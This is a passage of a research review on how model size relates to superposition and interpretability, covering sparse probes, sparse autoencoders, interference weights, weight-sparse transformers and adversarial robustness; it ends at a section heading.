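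Experiments on image classifiers suggest that wide networks may sometimes forget less because their features change less during training, rather than because they have more capacity. Earlier studies disagreed about whether width helps, and *The Importance of Being Lazy* (Graldi, Breccia et al., 2025) traces the disagreement to how researchers scale the initial weights and learning rates. With one method, features change less as the network becomes wider, and forgetting falls. With another, which keeps the amount of feature learning constant, extra width did not reduce forgetting. Smaller feature changes are unlikely to be the whole explanation for the OLMo results, since the larger models there did learn new features. The image classifiers also learned their tasks one after another, whereas pretraining mixes them.

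The advantage of larger models is hard to find at the sizes that companies use. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) further trained seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 4 billion to 80 billion parameters, on legal and medical data and found no consistent relation between size and forgetting. After training on legal data, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a test of general knowledge but 16.4% lower on multilingual robustness. The seven models also differ in architecture and pretraining, and some of the measured changes, such as longer or shorter answers, are not losses of knowledge. The study therefore cannot rule out a benefit of size, but any benefit was too small to stand out from the other differences between the models.

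## Neurons and extracted features in small and large models

If a larger model had enough neurons to represent each feature with a separate one, people could interpret it one neuron at a time. Studies of individual neurons have found that interpretability improves only partially with size in language models and not at all in vision models. Many researchers now use sparse autoencoders to extract features, and study those instead of neurons. These features depend on the autoencoder as well as the model, which makes small and large models hard to compare.

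### Looking for one neuron per feature

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues searched seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for neurons that match particular features. They tested more than 100 features in ten categories, including the language of a text, the part of speech of a word and the occupation of a person. For each feature they trained sparse probes, simple classifiers that detect the feature from a limited number of neurons in one layer. They reduced this number in steps from 256 to 1. If a single neuron does nearly as well as 256, the feature is concentrated in that neuron and fairly easy to interpret.

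On average, larger models concentrated features in fewer neurons. Features for programming languages and facts about people followed this pattern, but those for parts of speech and compound words looked much the same at every model size. For some of the simplest features of plain text, the smallest models seemed to use fewer neurons than the larger ones.

Gurnee and colleagues think that larger models learn rarer features and also split features into more specific ones. Some facts get their own neuron only once a model is large enough. As an example of splitting, a small model may have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in program code and capitals used for shouting online. A probe for capitals then needs several neurons in the larger model, so the feature looks less concentrated there.

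Neither process involves a larger model representing the same features with less interference. The average may also improve because small models haven't learned some of the facts, so no probe can find them there. The largest model has more neurons to search, about 524,000 compared with about 12,000 in the smallest, so its best match is likely to be better even if its typical neuron is no easier to interpret.

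A single interpretable neuron also accounts for less of a larger model's behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond almost only to French text. Setting one of them to zero raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% in the smallest model, but only 0.2% in the largest. The effect was 40 times smaller in a model with about 43 times as many neurons. Redundancy would explain this, because other neurons in the larger model could carry the same information, as the averaging account of scaling laws requires. Splitting would also explain it, if the larger model divides its knowledge of French among many specialised neurons.

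### Neurons that only look legible

Some neurons seem to respond to only one feature until researchers test them on more varied text. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to compound words such as "prime factors" but not to other phrases containing "prime" or "factors". They found many that did this almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases.

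Researchers usually look at the examples that activate a neuron most, but this shortcut can hide this behavior. For one neuron in the smallest model, 16 of the top 20 examples from a search of 10 billion tokens were German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who stopped there would probably conclude that the neuron stands for the German word for beauty. Another neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with a score above 0.95 out of 1, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activity. The rest came from section headings, which were too rare in the test data to affect the score.

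The model can still detect compound words by combining neurons. Three neurons in the same layer each respond to "social security" and to many other phrases, but those other phrases differ between neurons. The sum of their activations therefore separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other phrase the researchers observed. This works well for compound words because only one can end at any given token, so they rarely interfere with one another.

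Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs of superposition that don't depend on a list of features. In theory, neurons that detect many features in superposition should have large input weights and strongly negative biases. This combination was much more common in the first quarter of the layers than in later ones. The pattern held across the models they measured, so increasing model size, at least up to 6.9 billion parameters, does not seem to have removed superposition from the early layers.

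A sparse probe can find only features that researchers thought to look for, and a larger model may have features that are not on their list. The probe's result is also ambiguous when a feature needs several neurons. A model might represent living female footballers by combining separate, interpretable neurons for "living", "female" and "plays football", and a probe would find the same pattern if the three neurons were in superposition. Sparse autoencoders work without a list, but the ambiguity remains.

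### Asking people what a unit responds to

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) measured legibility with human participants in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They expected larger models to be more legible partly because such models can devote more units to features without superposition. A unit is either a neuron or a channel, a group of neurons that apply the same filter to different parts of an image.

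The participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, then chose which of two new images activates the unit more. The study covered 767 units in nine models, which had 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and were trained on 1 million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

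When the examples were natural images, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. If they guessed only when they didn't know the answer, they knew it about 60% of the time. They did no better on models with more parameters or more training images, and they did slightly worse on the newest architectures than on GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest model in the comparison.

Even the 80% score overstates how interpretable the models are, because the two new images were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the entire dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two models with slightly less extreme images, and accuracy fell sharply. When the examples were synthetic images generated to activate the unit, accuracy fell almost to chance.

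The study is a limited test of the effect of size because the largest model has only about 13 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the models also differ in architecture. It also assumes that features correspond to individual units, which need not be true even without interference, as the first section showed. The result is therefore evidence about how interpretable individual units are, but only weak evidence about how much features overlap.

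Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Researchers have since developed automated measures for testing vision models without human participants.

### Explanations written by language models

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues automated the task for language models at about the same time, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They gave GPT-4 text excerpts marked with a neuron's activations and asked it for a short explanation. A model then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token. The closer the predictions were to the real activations, the higher the explanation scored. They did this for every neuron in GPT-2.

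The vast majority of explanations scored poorly, according to OpenAI's announcement, republished by AI Singapore (2024). Scores rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations, though even GPT-4 did worse than people. They also rose when the researchers trained the model being explained with a different activation function, so how well a model can be explained depends partly on design choices other than size. Later work has tried to make models easier to explain by training them with sparse weights.

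These scores are hard to compare between small and large models because they also measure the ability of the model that writes the explanations. If neurons in a larger model respond to subtler properties of text, a weak explainer will miss them, and the larger model will seem harder to interpret than it is.

A high score does not guarantee a correct explanation either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons in GPT-2 XL respond to everything an explanation covers and nothing else, and whether changing a neuron's activation changes how the model handles the concept described. Even the explanations to which GPT-4 assigned the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little causal effect.

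Researchers now mostly apply automatic explanation to the features that sparse autoencoders extract. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models and tools, estimates that explaining 1.5 million features of GPT-2 costs $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes a hidden vector h and computes a strength for each of F dictionary entries, where F is usually much larger than the width:

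fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + bᵢ).

Here eᵢ is a list of weights for reading entry i, and bᵢ is a bias. The autoencoder then rebuilds the hidden vector from the entries' directions dᵢ, which have length 1, and a constant vector c:

h′ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F.

Training minimises the squared difference between h and h′ plus a penalty, λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_F). The penalty makes most strengths zero, so only a few entries describe each hidden vector. If the model forms each hidden vector by adding a few feature directions, the entries should come to match those features.

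The penalty can also produce dictionary entries that don't match the model's features. Suppose a model has two perpendicular features, each absent or present at strength 1. When both are present, using a separate entry for each gives a penalty of 2λ. A single entry for the combination, pointing halfway between the two directions, needs a strength of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.4λ. If the two features often occur together and the dictionary has room for another entry, training can lower the total loss by adding the combined one, even though the model represents the features separately. Researchers have found such spurious combinations in toy experiments but don't know how common they are in real models.

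Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest entries. They found that reconstruction improved according to scaling laws as they made the autoencoders larger or allowed more active entries. Larger autoencoders also generally did better on the team's measures of quality, including how well the entries recovered features the researchers expected to find and how easily the entries could be explained. They argue that dictionaries have to be very large because language models learn so many concepts.

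### Why larger models need larger dictionaries

By this reasoning, larger models need larger dictionaries because they have more features, which was the first section's objection to the scaling argument. But a wider model could need a larger dictionary even if it had no more features than a narrow one.

Dictionary size, like capacity estimates from geometry, is a poor way to count features, because some of the variation in hidden vectors may not come from a few features at a time. In the extreme case, a vector points in a completely random direction. If a dictionary has a million random directions, the closest one accounts for about 2.3% of the vector's squared length at a width of 1,024, but only 0.6% at 4,096. Reaching 2.3% at the larger width would take more than 10²⁰ directions. Unstructured variation is therefore much harder to reconstruct in a wide model, so a researcher who increases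 the dictionary until the error reaches a fixed target will end up with a larger dictionary for a wider model.

### Features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Before 2024, researchers had mainly applied sparse autoencoders to small language models, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They found features for famous people and places and for abstract properties such as sarcasm and errors in code. Many of these features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, responded to text in several languages and to images, although the autoencoders were trained only on text.

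In each dictionary, an average of fewer than 300 entries were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the hidden vectors. The larger dictionaries had many dead entries, which Templeton and colleagues define as entries never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Entries in the dictionary | Dead | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
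| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million |

A dictionary 32 times as large therefore had only about 11 times as many working entries. Templeton and colleagues expect better training methods to reduce the number of dead entries. Some entries counted as dead may only be rare, since a feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens has a 90% chance of not appearing in the sample.

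They also found that the less often a concept occurs, the larger a dictionary must be to include a feature for it. The pretraining experiments showed that larger models learn rarer tasks and facts, so a dictionary of fixed size will probably cover a smaller share of what a larger model represents.

The figure of 300 active entries depends on the strength of the penalty, which the researchers chose. It also leaves out any features in the unexplained part of the hidden vectors, which could be up to 35% of the variance. It may therefore differ from k, the number of features active at once. If k were 300, the formula for read-out noise would give 0.27 at a width of 4,096 and 0.14 at 16,384.

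The study shows that sparse autoencoders can find legible features in a large model, but not that these features are more legible than a small model's, because Templeton and colleagues studied only one model, whose size Anthropic has not disclosed. They also acknowledge that their set of features is incomplete and that they have no rigorous way to check whether the features capture what the model computes.

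### Comparing sizes within one family

A fairer comparison would use models of different sizes from the same family and treat them all the same way. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides the material for one. It is a public release of sparse autoencoders trained on every layer of five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. At four depths in each model, it includes autoencoders with dictionaries of about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1 million entries. The four depths are about the same fraction of the way through each model, and the autoencoders share a learning rate and batch size.

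McDougall and colleagues measure legibility by having a language model write an explanation of an entry, then use it to sort text sequences into those that activate the entry and those that do not. They report scores for the 1-billion-parameter model, where entries that are active less often are slightly easier to explain. Zimmermann and colleagues found no meaningful relation between activation frequency and legibility in vision models. Wider dictionaries and a larger number of active entries improved McDougall and colleagues' reconstruction without much effect on legibility, but Gao and colleagues, using a different measure, found that explanations generally improve with autoencoder size.

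Scores for one model cannot show whether legibility changes with size. The autoencoders also cannot directly show whether larger models activate more features at once, which is the main uncertainty about read-out noise, because McDougall and colleagues trained them to target an average of 10, 50 or 150 active entries at each of the four depths, regardless of model size. Researchers could instead compare how many active entries each model needs to reach the same reconstruction error. If larger models needed more, that would be consistent with a growing k, though unstructured variation in wider hidden vectors could also raise the number.

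The usual measures of reconstruction error also have problems. One is the share of variance that the autoencoder fails to explain, but directions with little variance can still matter to the model's predictions. Another is how much the model's loss rises when the reconstructed vectors replace the real ones. This measures the effect on predictions, but the same rise in loss is more serious for a larger model. The gains from scale shrink as models grow, so a rise of 0.1 undoes a larger increase in scale for a large model than for a small one.

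### Separating the model from the dictionary

Suppose that researchers train a million-entry dictionary on a small model and another on a large one, and find that the large model's entries are easier to explain. The large model may have cleaner features, but its dictionary also covers a smaller share of its features, and the ones it covers may be unusually easy to explain. If the researchers give the large model a larger dictionary to compensate, the dictionary's size may explain the better scores. In either case, the training settings may also have suited one model better than the other.

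Feature splitting makes it harder to compare small and large models. A small dictionary may have one entry for a general concept that a larger dictionary divides into several narrower ones. This happens even when both dictionaries describe the same model, so finding finer features in a larger model does not show that the model itself makes finer distinctions. Small dictionaries also miss some features altogether. McDougall and colleagues list splitting and missing features as open problems, along with measuring how much the missing features matter.

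Researchers could reduce these problems by training dictionaries of several sizes on each model and comparing whole curves rather than single points. They could also compare legibility among entries that are active equally often, since rarer entries score slightly higher, and check whether the same features appear in models of different sizes. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points may find different features, so researchers would need to compare agreement between models with agreement between runs. Gemma Scope 2 includes some autoencoders trained from several random starting points, which makes this comparison possible.

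None of these comparisons would measure interference directly. Autoencoders were designed to extract legible features from models with a great deal of superposition, and they can do so. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how much the features interfere with one another inside the model.

### Does legibility rise with capability?

The best-known argument that more capable models should become easier to understand comes from Chris Olah, who later worked on the superposition paper by Elhage and colleagues. Evan Hubinger gives his interpretation of it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a post he discussed with Olah. In this account, very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Slightly stronger ones are harder because they can't express the right concepts and rely on confused ones instead. As models approach human ability, their concepts become crisper and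 more like ours. Beyond that level, Olah expects concepts to stay crisp but become alien, making models harder to understand again.

This argument does not depend on interference. A model could learn better concepts and still store them with as much overlap as before.

Olah later played down the conjecture in a comment on *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, a forum post about whether it applies to language models. He had drawn the graph for a talk in about 2017 and called it "a vague intuition". His examples came from image models. A network that recognises handwritten digits is easy to understand without a hidden layer and very hard with one. AlexNet, a much stronger image classifier, is noticeably easier to understand than the network with a hidden layer, and InceptionV1 is easier still. He said these observations were not rigorous or systematic.

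Olah's examples also concern capability rather than size. AlexNet has about 60 million parameters, roughly nine times as many as InceptionV1. Olah's examples end with InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues start their comparison with that model and find no further improvement in legibility among its successors. Legibility may already have peaked, or the improvement from AlexNet to InceptionV1 may have had more to do with their designs than with a general trend.

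Olah listed several other explanations. The stronger image models may have had less superposition. They also learned from harder datasets, which may have reduced overfitting, where a model memorises peculiarities of its training examples. The two could be connected, because a feature that detects one peculiar example is active extremely rarely and is therefore well suited to superposition. Olah thinks superposition is the main obstacle to legibility in language models, since their features seem to be much sparser than those of image models.

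Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher and co-author of the Pythia study, doubted that the curve applies to language models at all. Small image models are hard to interpret, but one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones. The curve could still apply if one-layer transformers count as very simple models and current large models are still in the middle range, where models are hard to interpret. But then it would give no clear prediction about the next generation of models, unless someone could say where that range ends.

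Some researchers think larger models are probably harder to interpret, even apart from having more abilities to explain. Others reply that, among models with the same capability, a larger one should need less superposition and so be easier to interpret. The toy models support the claim that larger models need less superposition when the two models represent the same features and activate the same number of them, but less superposition does not necessarily make neurons easier to interpret.

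The reply could be tested by training a small model for longer than a large one until both reach the same loss, as Marek and colleagues did to study forgetting. If features in the larger model were easier to extract and explain, that would be good evidence for an advantage of size. The advantage would not necessarily carry over to commercial models, because developers make models larger to make them more capable, which gives the larger models more to represent as well as more room.

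Researchers on the two sides may also mean different things by "easier to interpret". Some report informally that their tools work better on larger models, perhaps because the representations have more structure. Individual features could become easier to interpret even as the model as a whole becomes harder to understand. If a small model has a million features and people can explain 80% of them, 200,000 remain unexplained. If a larger model has 10 million and people can explain 90%, a million remain. The larger model is better for someone who wants to find a feature for a particular concept, but someone who needs to show that no feature is dangerous would have five times as many unexplained features to check.

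## Harmful connections inside trained transformers

To understand how a model uses its features, researchers need to know the connections between them as well as the features themselves. Features that share dimensions acquire some connections that serve no purpose. Researchers have found such connections in a trained language model and measured how much they raise its loss, but only at one model size. The main experiment that varied size used unusual transformers in which most weights are zero.

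### How shared dimensions create unwanted connections

In the earlier example of three features in two dimensions, a layer might only have to pass each feature on unchanged. The connection from one feature to another's output is the inner product of their directions. Each feature's connection to itself is 1, as required, but the six connections between different features are −1/2 instead of 0.

Researchers call a connection like this, calculated by multiplying the matrices between two components, a virtual weight. It is an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions and seems to exist only because features share dimensions. Some interference weights are unavoidable when the number of features, n, is larger than the number of dimensions, m. The ideal table of connections has n linearly independent rows, but a table that passes through m dimensions can have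 at most m, so no choice of directions can produce the ideal table.

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) compares two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between a model's virtual weights and the ideal ones, and the second depends on how the loss changes when a single virtual weight is set to zero. They can give different results. For example, if a feature's direction has length 0.9 instead of 1, its connection to itself is 0.81. The missing 0.19 is interference under the first definition, but the whole connection is real under the second because removing it would raise the loss. The first definition also requires the ideal weights, which nobody knows for a language model.

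In one experiment, researchers trained a toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions twice, from different random starting points. The wanted connections were clearly positive both times, but the unwanted ones, called interference weights, were unrelated between the two models. Anthropic researchers had seen a similar pattern in one-layer language models, which suggests that those models have interference weights too.

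In a second toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and more complicated connections to learn, many interference weights were as large as real ones, so ignoring small weights would not exclude all the interference. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a method for ranking the virtual weights in a toy model of this kind. Removing the lowest-ranked weights lowered the model's loss, so the interference was measurably harming its performance.

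Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat their note like preliminary results shown at a lab meeting. They think interference weights can probably be ignored when checking whether a model is safe, but they are not convinced.

### A one-layer transformer written out in full

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer trained on English text and code. The model has a width of 256, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters. They trained a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts a component's output from its input. The transcoder replaced the model's 1,024 neurons with 4,096 features that are easier to interpret.

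They then calculated every virtual weight between the model's tokens, positions, features and outputs, including those that pass through its four attention heads. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. With a correction for the transcoder's errors, the expanded model gives exactly the same outputs as the original.

The model cannot set these weights independently. On the direct path from input tokens to output tokens, for example, the vector for an input token has only 256 entries, which determine its connections to all 4,096 possible next tokens. If training changes the vector to strengthen one connection, it changes many others as well.

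Turner and colleagues measure each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness is how much the weight affects the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a weight w from an input token to an output token with probability p, it is approximately

½ × w² × p(1 − p),

averaged over all the text, with a value of zero wherever the input token is absent. The unit is the nat, the same unit as the loss. When the input token is present, a weight of 1 has an effectiveness of 0.045 if p is 10%, but only 0.000005 if p is 0.001%. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if the rest of the model makes its target very unlikely.

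Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when researchers remove the weight. A weight that lowers the loss has positive helpfulness, and one that raises it is harmful. For the same kind of weight, removal changes the loss by

log(1 − p(1 − e^(−w)))

when some other token comes next, and by w more than that when the target token does. A positive weight therefore does a little harm whenever its target is wrong and much more good when it is right. A weight of 1 to a token with a constant probability of 0.1% is helpful overall if that token comes next more than about 0.06% of the time.

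### The connection from "IN" to "utions"

The training text includes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" in capitals. Given the text up to "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", although no single path through the model ranks "E" first. The attention path scores "ely" highest, and the path through the neurons scores "ATION" highest. "E" ranks first overall because every path gives it a fairly high score.

The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight makes the prediction worse whenever it has any effect. Nothing in training would have made the weight large if it could have been set separately. The other paths make "utions" so unlikely that this weight is only about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". The harm is therefore small, and removing the weight would have improved predictions little.

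When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped out of the top places, and "T" and "E" came first and second. This example does not depend on the transcoder's quality, because the direct path connects tokens to tokens.

Some large virtual weights are helpful. For example, a feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to pieces of Chinese characters. But a feature for the ends of words in European languages, especially French, has its largest weights to pieces of Arabic script, and these are harmful. Ranking the weights by effectiveness moved the Arabic pieces down the list but left other harmful weights among the helpful ones.

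### How much harm the interference does

Most of the virtual weights hardly affect the output. The table shows how the loss on new text rose as Turner and colleagues removed weights, starting with the least effective.

| Virtual weights removed | Remaining | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | about 182 million | 0.00015 |
| 70% | about 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | about 50 million | 0.070 |

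The full model's loss is 4.9 nats lower than that of a model that gives every token the same probability. Removing 70% of the virtual weights undoes only about 0.2% of that improvement.

The least effective weights do almost no harm, so pruning them is a weak test of how much harm interference causes. Turner and colleagues also estimated the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights, using a billion tokens of text. By these estimates, about 47.6% of the weights were helpful, 12.7% had no effect, and about 40% were harmful, but many estimates were too close to zero to be sure of their sign. In a separate sample, the most effective helpful weight in each part of the model was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

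In the random sample, the harmful effects totaled about 8% of the helpful ones. Scaled up to the whole model, the totals are about 6.1 nats of help and 0.5 nats of harm. These figures are only a rough guide, because 6.1 nats is more than the model's entire improvement over uniform guessing. Effects measured one weight at a time don't necessarily sum to their combined effect, so removing all the harmful weights together could change the loss by much more or less than 0.5 nats.

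Some of the harm may also come from incomplete training, since the loss was still falling when training stopped. More training would probably not remove all of it, because interference weights in the toy models remained after the loss had stopped improving.

### Why the expanded model is still hard to read

Removing this model's interference weights would leave far too many meaningful connections for researchers to read like a program, as they had hoped to do. If 47.6% of the virtual weights are helpful, about 158 million would remain, more than fifty times the number of parameters in the original model. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1% of the virtual weights, about as many as the original has parameters, the model's predictions became much worse.

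A less strict standard requires fewer connections. Keeping the most helpful 2.4% of the weights, about 8 million connections, would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, and keeping 13.6%, about 45 million, would preserve 99%. Those are still large numbers for a model with one layer.

Turner and colleagues suspect that the problem is the choice of units. For example, the model may have learned that tokens that end words are followed by tokens that begin new ones. This is one rule if the units are groups of tokens. If the units are single tokens and each group has 1,000 of them, the same rule takes a million virtual weights. All of these weights are helpful, so removing interference would not shorten the description. The transcoder is also imperfect, and several of its features are polysemantic.

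In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) tried different units, splitting each matrix of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into a sum of simple parts, chosen so that each input needs only a few of them. Many of the parts were easy to interpret. Olah and colleagues doubt that a sum is always the right description. For example, if two features point in opposite directions along one dimension and the model must double both, a single weight of 2 doubles both. Adding a separate weight of 2 for each feature would give a weight of 4.

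### What one model size leaves open

Turner and colleagues show that interference weights exist in a trained transformer. They studied only one model, so they cannot show how the harm changes with size. A wider model should have smaller unwanted connections, because its features overlap less. But it may also have more features, and the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of features. As with read-out noise, the total disturbance depends on how many features are active at once.

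Anthropic researchers had earlier examined virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Many of these weights connected features that were never active together in millions of tokens, so those weights had no effect on that text. This is consistent with interference in a large model, but it does not show whether large models have more or less interference than small ones.

A direct test would be to train one-layer models of several widths on the same text with the same vocabulary, then compare the total harm with the total help in each. This should be feasible for the direct path between tokens, where calculating helpfulness takes little compute and no transcoder is needed. At larger scales, the main obstacle is the number of virtual weights. Two layers with ten million features each would have 100 trillion connections between them.

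### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Another way to deal with unwanted connections is to train a model with few connections of any kind. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries in every matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can read from or write to only a few entries of the hidden vector, which discourages the model from spreading a feature over many of them.

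The researchers measured legibility on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15. A circuit here is a set of neurons and other small components, together with the nonzero weights between them. They removed components by fixing them at their average values. Circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model with the same loss on general code. The circuit for closing strings needed nine connections.

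The researchers then varied model size by widening the hidden vector while keeping the number of layers constant. The models had about 10 million to 1 billion parameters in total, of which 0.9 million to 14.8 million were nonzero. For a fixed total, allowing more nonzero weights improved predictions but made circuits larger. For a fixed number of nonzero weights, larger models made better predictions and had smaller circuits, so extra size improved the trade-off between capability and legibility.

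This result supports the idea that features are easier to separate when a model has more room for them. The larger models spread the same number of connections over more components, so each component had fewer. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) uses the same approach to improve performance, dividing a fixed number of weights among more neurons. By contrast, ordinary scaling adds connections faster than neurons. Doubling the width of a dense layer quadruples its connections, so each neuron has twice as many. The result therefore does not show that models scaled in the ordinary way have circuits that are easier to interpret.

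A smaller study suggests that the extra room helps less without sparsity. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained 35 five-layer models on children's stories. They varied the number of neurons per layer and how many could be active at once, keeping the hidden vector 256 wide. They used automatic explanations to score how legible the neurons were, much as McDougall and colleagues did for dictionary entries, on a scale where guessing would score 0.5.

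| Neurons per layer | Active at once | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | no limit | 0.565 |
| 1,024 | no limit | 0.605 |
| 8,192 | no limit | 0.667 |
| 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Having 32 times as many neurons raised the score by 0.10, and limiting how many could be active raised it by another 0.20. Each score comes from only 100 neurons, so the small differences between the first three rows are uncertain. The study also did not test a wider hidden vector, which should bring the benefit if the scaling argument is right.

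The OpenAI method is hard to scale. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. Their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because current chips are designed to multiply dense matrices. On harder tasks, some features were still spread over several components that also had other functions. The researchers do not expect sparse models to match the most capable dense ones, but they hope to reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020.

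A different measure of legibility gave a different result. The measure was whether each component in a circuit could be reduced to two values, such as "on" and "off", without harming performance. This worked better in larger models, although the results were noisy. But among models of the same total size, it also worked better in those with more nonzero weights, even though their circuits were larger.

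### Small circuits can misrepresent the model

A small circuit is useful only if the full model works the same way. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the OpenAI experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, as in the original study, and the circuits looked interpretable. But some did not work the same way as the model they came from.

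In one test, Drori changed a task so that the correct answer was nonsense. A sentence such as "when leo went to the woods" had to continue with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. The search still found a circuit of about 30 components that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 components. Searching for a circuit can therefore produce a behaviour that the full model doesn't have.

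Another task was to supply the final pronoun in sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where it refers to the first person. In the examples used for the search, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's. The full model did not depend on that shortcut, since it was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender. Of 100 searches, 77 found a circuit that did well enough on the original examples, but many of those circuits almost always failed when the genders matched.

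Some components also changed their function, including one that identified questions in the circuit but not in the full model. Drori set removed components to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used average values, which Drori acknowledges might have given more faithful circuits. With averages, even the pronoun task needed about 100 components. Drori's criticism applies to the search for circuits, not to training models with sparse weights.

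It also weakens the result about model size, because Gao and colleagues measured legibility by circuit size. A larger model gives the search more components to choose from, so the search may find a smaller circuit even if the model is no easier to understand. The OpenAI study does include some evidence that its circuits are faithful. Removing a circuit's components severely damaged the full model's performance on the task. The researchers also found that a circuit tracks nested brackets by averaging over the preceding text, and correctly predicted that long lists would cause the full model to make mistakes.

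Sparse training also seems to make individual weights easier to interpret, based on evidence that does not depend on finding circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed single weights and had a language model write a rule for when each one matters. They counted a weight as interpretable if its rule held up on new text. In the OpenAI model, 15% of the nonzero weights met this standard. In two models that Drori had trained with the same architecture, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse one and 1.5% for the dense one. Most of the nonzero weights still had no reliable explanation.

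Comparing model sizes properly would require a stricter test of circuits. If one component raises an output by 3 and another lowers it by 3, removing both leaves the output unchanged, and a search may wrongly treat both as irrelevant. Braun and colleagues guard against this by also removing supposedly irrelevant parts in whatever combination does the most damage. Repeating the OpenAI comparison with such a test would show whether circuits in larger sparse models are still smaller when they are required to match how the full model works.

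## Whether larger models are harder to disturb with adversarial inputs

Interference might also affect a model's behaviour, which researchers can test without a list of its features. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong, even though the right answer is the same. If these alterations exploit overlap between features, and larger models have less overlap, larger models should be harder to mislead. Experiments on toy models support the link between overlap and adversarial examples. In language models, however, greater size only sometimes improves robustness, and usually by less than training does.

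### Why the worst case differs from ordinary noise

In ordinary text, the errors that active features cause in a reading partly cancel. An adversary can choose changes whose errors all add up. Suppose the adversary can slightly change the strength of every feature except the one being read, and the squares of the changes may add up to at most ε². The reading can then move by as much as ε times the square root of the summed pairwise overlaps. For n random directions in m dimensions, that is about

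ε × √(n/m).

At a width of 4,096 with ten features per dimension and ε = 0.1, changing each feature by about 0.0005 is enough to move the reading by 0.32. This is an upper limit rather than a forecast, because real adversaries change pixels or words and cannot set each feature separately.

Ordinary read-out noise depends on the number of active features, whereas the limit on worst-case disturbance from an adversarial input depends on the number of features represented per dimension. If a model quadruples both its width and its number of features while the number active at once stays the same, ordinary noise halves but the worst case does not change. By this calculation, larger models should become more robust only if their number of features grows more slowly than their width.

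### Superposition and robustness in toy models

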